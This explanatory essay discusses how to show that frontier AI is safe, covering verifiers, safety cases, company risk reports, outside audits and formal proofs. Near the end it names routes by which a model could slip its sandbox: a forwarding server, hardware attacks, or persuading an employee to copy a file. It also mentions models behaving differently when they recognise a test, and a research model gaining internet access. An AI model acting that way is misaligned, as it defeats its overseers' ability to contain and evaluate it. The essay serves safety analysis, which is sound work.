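A neural network that does all the driving is hard to analyse, but it performs only one task. Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, perform many, including writing software, answering questions about biology and carrying out long tasks on computers. Researchers who fear that such systems could cause a catastrophe have looked to aviation and nuclear power for ways to show that a system is safe. Some want developers to provide mathematical guarantees, while others want them to write safety cases, which OpenAI has begun to do for its own models.

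### A verifier between the AI and the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear power plants, and should meet standards at least as strict. They do not think testing alone can show that a system meets such standards. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day.

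Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI's proposed action satisfies the specification, and produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Nobody has to understand how the AI works, because its output has no effect until the verifier approves it. The governor in the British white paper on nuclear robots is an example of the same idea.

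Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir (all the figures are invented). The reservoir covers 2 square kilometres, the water is 9.4 metres deep, and the specification is that it must never exceed 10 metres. The world model assumes only that no more than 500 cubic metres of water can flow in each second, and doesn't predict the weather. If the AI proposes to release 200 cubic metres a second for the next hour, the level can rise by at most 54 centimetres, to 9.94 metres, so the verifier approves the proposal. It rejects a proposal to release only 100 cubic metres a second, because the level could then reach 10.12 metres.

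Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through trained simulators that people cannot inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers have eleven levels, with standardised tests near the bottom and a proof short enough for a person to read and check at the top. Only the top three levels give what they consider a strong guarantee, and all three involve a mathematical bound on what the checks could have missed.

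The guarantee also depends on the world model being right. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is 99.98% for a day but only 42% for ten years. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a backup system ready to take over.

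Besides aircraft and nuclear plants, Dalrymple and colleagues cite medical devices and bridges as precedents. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures helped cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. These examples support asking for strong evidence when a failure could kill many people, but they give much less support to relying mainly on proof. Airbus kept its integration tests, and British nuclear inspectors ask for two legs of evidence. None of the regulators in these cases accepted a proof that a whole machine was safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend investing in testing, as one of several layers of protection.

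### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics reply that a proof is about symbols, and nobody can describe the parts of the world that matter most accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, using an AI that designs DNA sequences and verifies that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. Verifying this for a new sequence would require a model of what a new virus does inside a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

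One critic described the aim as a guaranteed failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair, because the approach seeks a bound on the probability of failure and the specification itself can allow for some risk. Even with that correction, the difficulty remains, because proving that a new sequence has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing an epidemic requires much the same knowledge of biology as proving that it has no chance.

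A better reply is that the world model can be cautious instead of exact. The reservoir's verifier needed only a limit on the inflow, and the formula for following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety needed only a limit on how hard the car in front might brake. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way, by listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. This works if the list is short. If the model assumes a chatbot's user might do anything with an answer, the verifier will have to reject most chemistry lessons. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can find limits on human behaviour that are both true and narrow enough to be useful.

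Supporters have also answered the DNA objection by changing the specification so that a synthesis machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A small program could enforce that rule, and a proof could show that it does so without any model of the human body. But the biologists on the board would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous, and researchers would have to wait for approval to try a new sequence.

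Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for somebody to build an adequate model of it. This is not very convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas the verifier has to cover every plan, using a model that people have some reason to trust. They are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people challenge those assumptions.

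Some critics complain that supporters of guarantees cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general-purpose AI to argue that they are necessary. The precedents in aviation and nuclear power have the same limitation, because the systems in which proof worked had engineers who could already specify what each function should do.

The proof must also describe the system that people are actually using. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that companies or countries could check one another's proofs even if they had little trust in each other, and compare this to the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible. But a customer who uses a model over the internet cannot see which program is running. At Sizewell B, engineers had to show that the contents of the memory chips matched the source code. An outsider would need similar access to an AI company's computers,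 and again after every update.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases are less ambitious, because a developer can build one from whatever evidence is available. Martinez Suñe sees them as a way to combine methods that AI safety researchers have mostly developed separately. Two influential proposals for frontier AI safety cases were published in 2024. In one, Clymer and colleagues noted that six British industries used safety cases. In the other, Buhl and colleagues pointed to nuclear power, aviation and self-driving vehicles. The UK's AI Security Institute then made safety cases a research priority, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

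Much of this work argues that a model is safe because it cannot do serious harm. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot carry out a new kind of cyberattack, and offers as evidence that it failed all 60 difficult hacking tasks in a test. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the model would solve fewer than 5% of such tasks. To support the claim about cyberattacks, the developer must also argue that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers used the model as skilfully as a criminal would, and that the model was not holding back.

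In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety and law researchers at the University of York, found that one published safety case template puts evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. They argue more generally that AI researchers have borrowed the name and diagrams of the safety case but not enough of the method.

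Their main criticism is that most frontier AI proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers in nuclear power and aviation start the safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. Under these proposals, a model counts as safe because testers found no problem rather than because of how the developer built it. Aircraft engine makers do test what happens when an engine hits a bird, but that test is one step in an argument that began with the design. A comparable AI safety case might explain what the developer left out of the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons.

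Feakins and colleagues argue that other industries' use of safety cases gives no reason to expect them to work for AI if frontier developers adopt none of the techniques used in those industries. That is a fair point, but safety cases have had problems in those industries too. ONR rewrote its guidance in June 2026 because nuclear safety cases had become too bureaucratic. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticises the use of safety cases for AI, thinks developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case requires its writers to do this throughout development.

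### What companies and auditors do now

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Its guidelines therefore cover development as well as release, which addresses part of the York criticism. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

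In an article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that the case has to cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, contains it during training, and monitors it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument. If somebody finds a new flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run. At the time, the company was still putting these guidelines into practice.

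By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release. It had recently paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days because a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. Even testing this demanding can find holes but cannot show that none remain.

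Anthropic publishes risk reports, which serve a similar purpose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) later reviewed a section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. It then updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the update.

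In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a review published in October, METR tentatively agreed with the new rating, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

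The same reasoning applies to a nuclear glovebox robot, which is safe without any evidence about its software if its arm is too weak to break the glovebox wall. But the argument no longer holds once somebody fits a stronger arm, and AI companies are trying to make their models more capable. The rating is also harder to check than a nuclear one, because nobody has agreed on a test for "low", whereas a nuclear inspector can compare a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000 with 46,000 test results.

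Outside assessors are starting to work inside AI companies. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. In November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

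The US government has also promoted outside audits. In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

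The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, a month after they hire the auditors. The auditors may therefore start work before they have definite standards to audit against. Ontario Hydro had a similar problem at Darlington, where the lack of an accepted definition of "good enough" software complicated licensing. In an undated policy statement, OpenAI backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors and another on independent safety assessments, which could eventually help.

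### Which conditions carry over

The earlier cases depended on several conditions that frontier AI only partly meets. Airbus's engineers had a written requirement for each function, but nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose assistant. A developer can require it to avoid harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what happens next. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden words, is easy to check but also easy to get round. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even a good substitute may stop being a reliable measure of harm once a capable AI optimises for it.

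Narrower properties are easier to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These are properties of ordinary software and equipment around the AI, so the difficulty of a proof would not depend on the model's size. Some properties of the ACAS Xu networks took hours to prove even though each network had only 300 units, and frontier models are vastly larger.

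Frontier AI only partly meets the need for a fixed version to test. A developer can freeze a model's weights and run the same file a million times, whereas a drone's motors wear out. But OpenAI's guidelines apply during training, when the weights are changing, and a finished model can behave differently when given new instructions or tools. New models also arrive quickly, while reviews can take months or years. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR's review appeared more than three months after that date, on 20 October. Canada's regulator took three years to license the shutdown software at Darlington.

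Known operating conditions are the hardest part of these precedents to carry over to frontier AI. Engineers could define the range of pressures a reactor's software might receive, and European regulators could specify the cut-ins a car must handle. A chatbot accepts any text, and some users look for text that defeats its safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that several different models could screen for malicious inputs, much as a car can combine several kinds of sensor. This helps much less if the models make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. An attacker will also search for inputs that get past them all.

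The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track. If a model behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test, 46,000 perfect results show only that it behaves well in tests. A reactor's shutdown software can contain a fault that no test triggers, but it doesn't detect tests and behave differently during them. Developers of frontier AI therefore need evidence of both how often a model behaves well and why.

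Independent assessment has made more progress. OpenAI's dissenting report and its outside assessors provide part of what ONR expects from the second leg of evidence. But at Sizewell B, the operator also needed the regulator's approval to load fuel. None of the commitments that the White House published gives an auditor the power to stop a release.

### When proofs become cheap

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that even simple proofs about software took a lot of specialised labour. They proposed training an AI to do this work by letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it would learn mathematics and computer science but little about the outside world. General-purpose AI can already do some of this work, as the April 2026 experiment with the compression program showed.

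Making proofs easier to produce reduces only the proving part of assurance work. Suppose engineers spend 2,000 hours on the evidence for a governor: 1,000 on the proof, 300 on the specification, and 700 on testing the sensors and hardware (again, the figures are invented). If AI cuts the proof work by 99%, the total falls to 1,010 hours, about half. Eliminating the proof work entirely would save only another ten hours. The remaining work is deciding what to prove and finding out whether the real equipment matches the model.

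Even so, halving the cost could change what is practical. AI companies change their software constantly, so they would benefit even more than Airbus did from proofs they can rerun after each change, especially if an AI can repair broken proofs overnight. Dalrymple and colleagues argue similarly that, for whole systems, a company has to repeat expensive tests for each new model but can reuse good specifications and verification methods at much lower cost.

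The best candidates for formal proof are ordinary programs whose failure would matter, such as the software that isolates a model during training, controls access to its weights or stops it on command. Despite his scepticism, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of the AI itself. He also thinks a developer that offered only verified tools would lose to competitors with more general systems.

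For the isolation software, the specification might be that no program inside the sandbox can send data to an address that isn't on an approved list. An AI could prove this for every possible program, including ones written by a model trying to escape, which is more than testing could ever cover. But if one of the approved addresses belongs to a server that forwards messages elsewhere, the model can reach the internet without violating the specification. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. And if the model persuades an employee to copy a file for it, the data never passes through the software that the proof covers.

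Making proofs easier to produce also creates more work for whoever receives them. A company could submit thousands of pages of AI-written specifications and proofs with a safety case. A proof checker could check the proofs quickly, but people would still have to read the specifications, because a property can be true but irrelevant. Given the faults found in Lean in 2026, an auditor would be wise to check important proofs with a second tool. If the company and the auditor ask the same AI model whether the specification is complete, they may miss the same omission. ONR's limits on double counting would be useful here.
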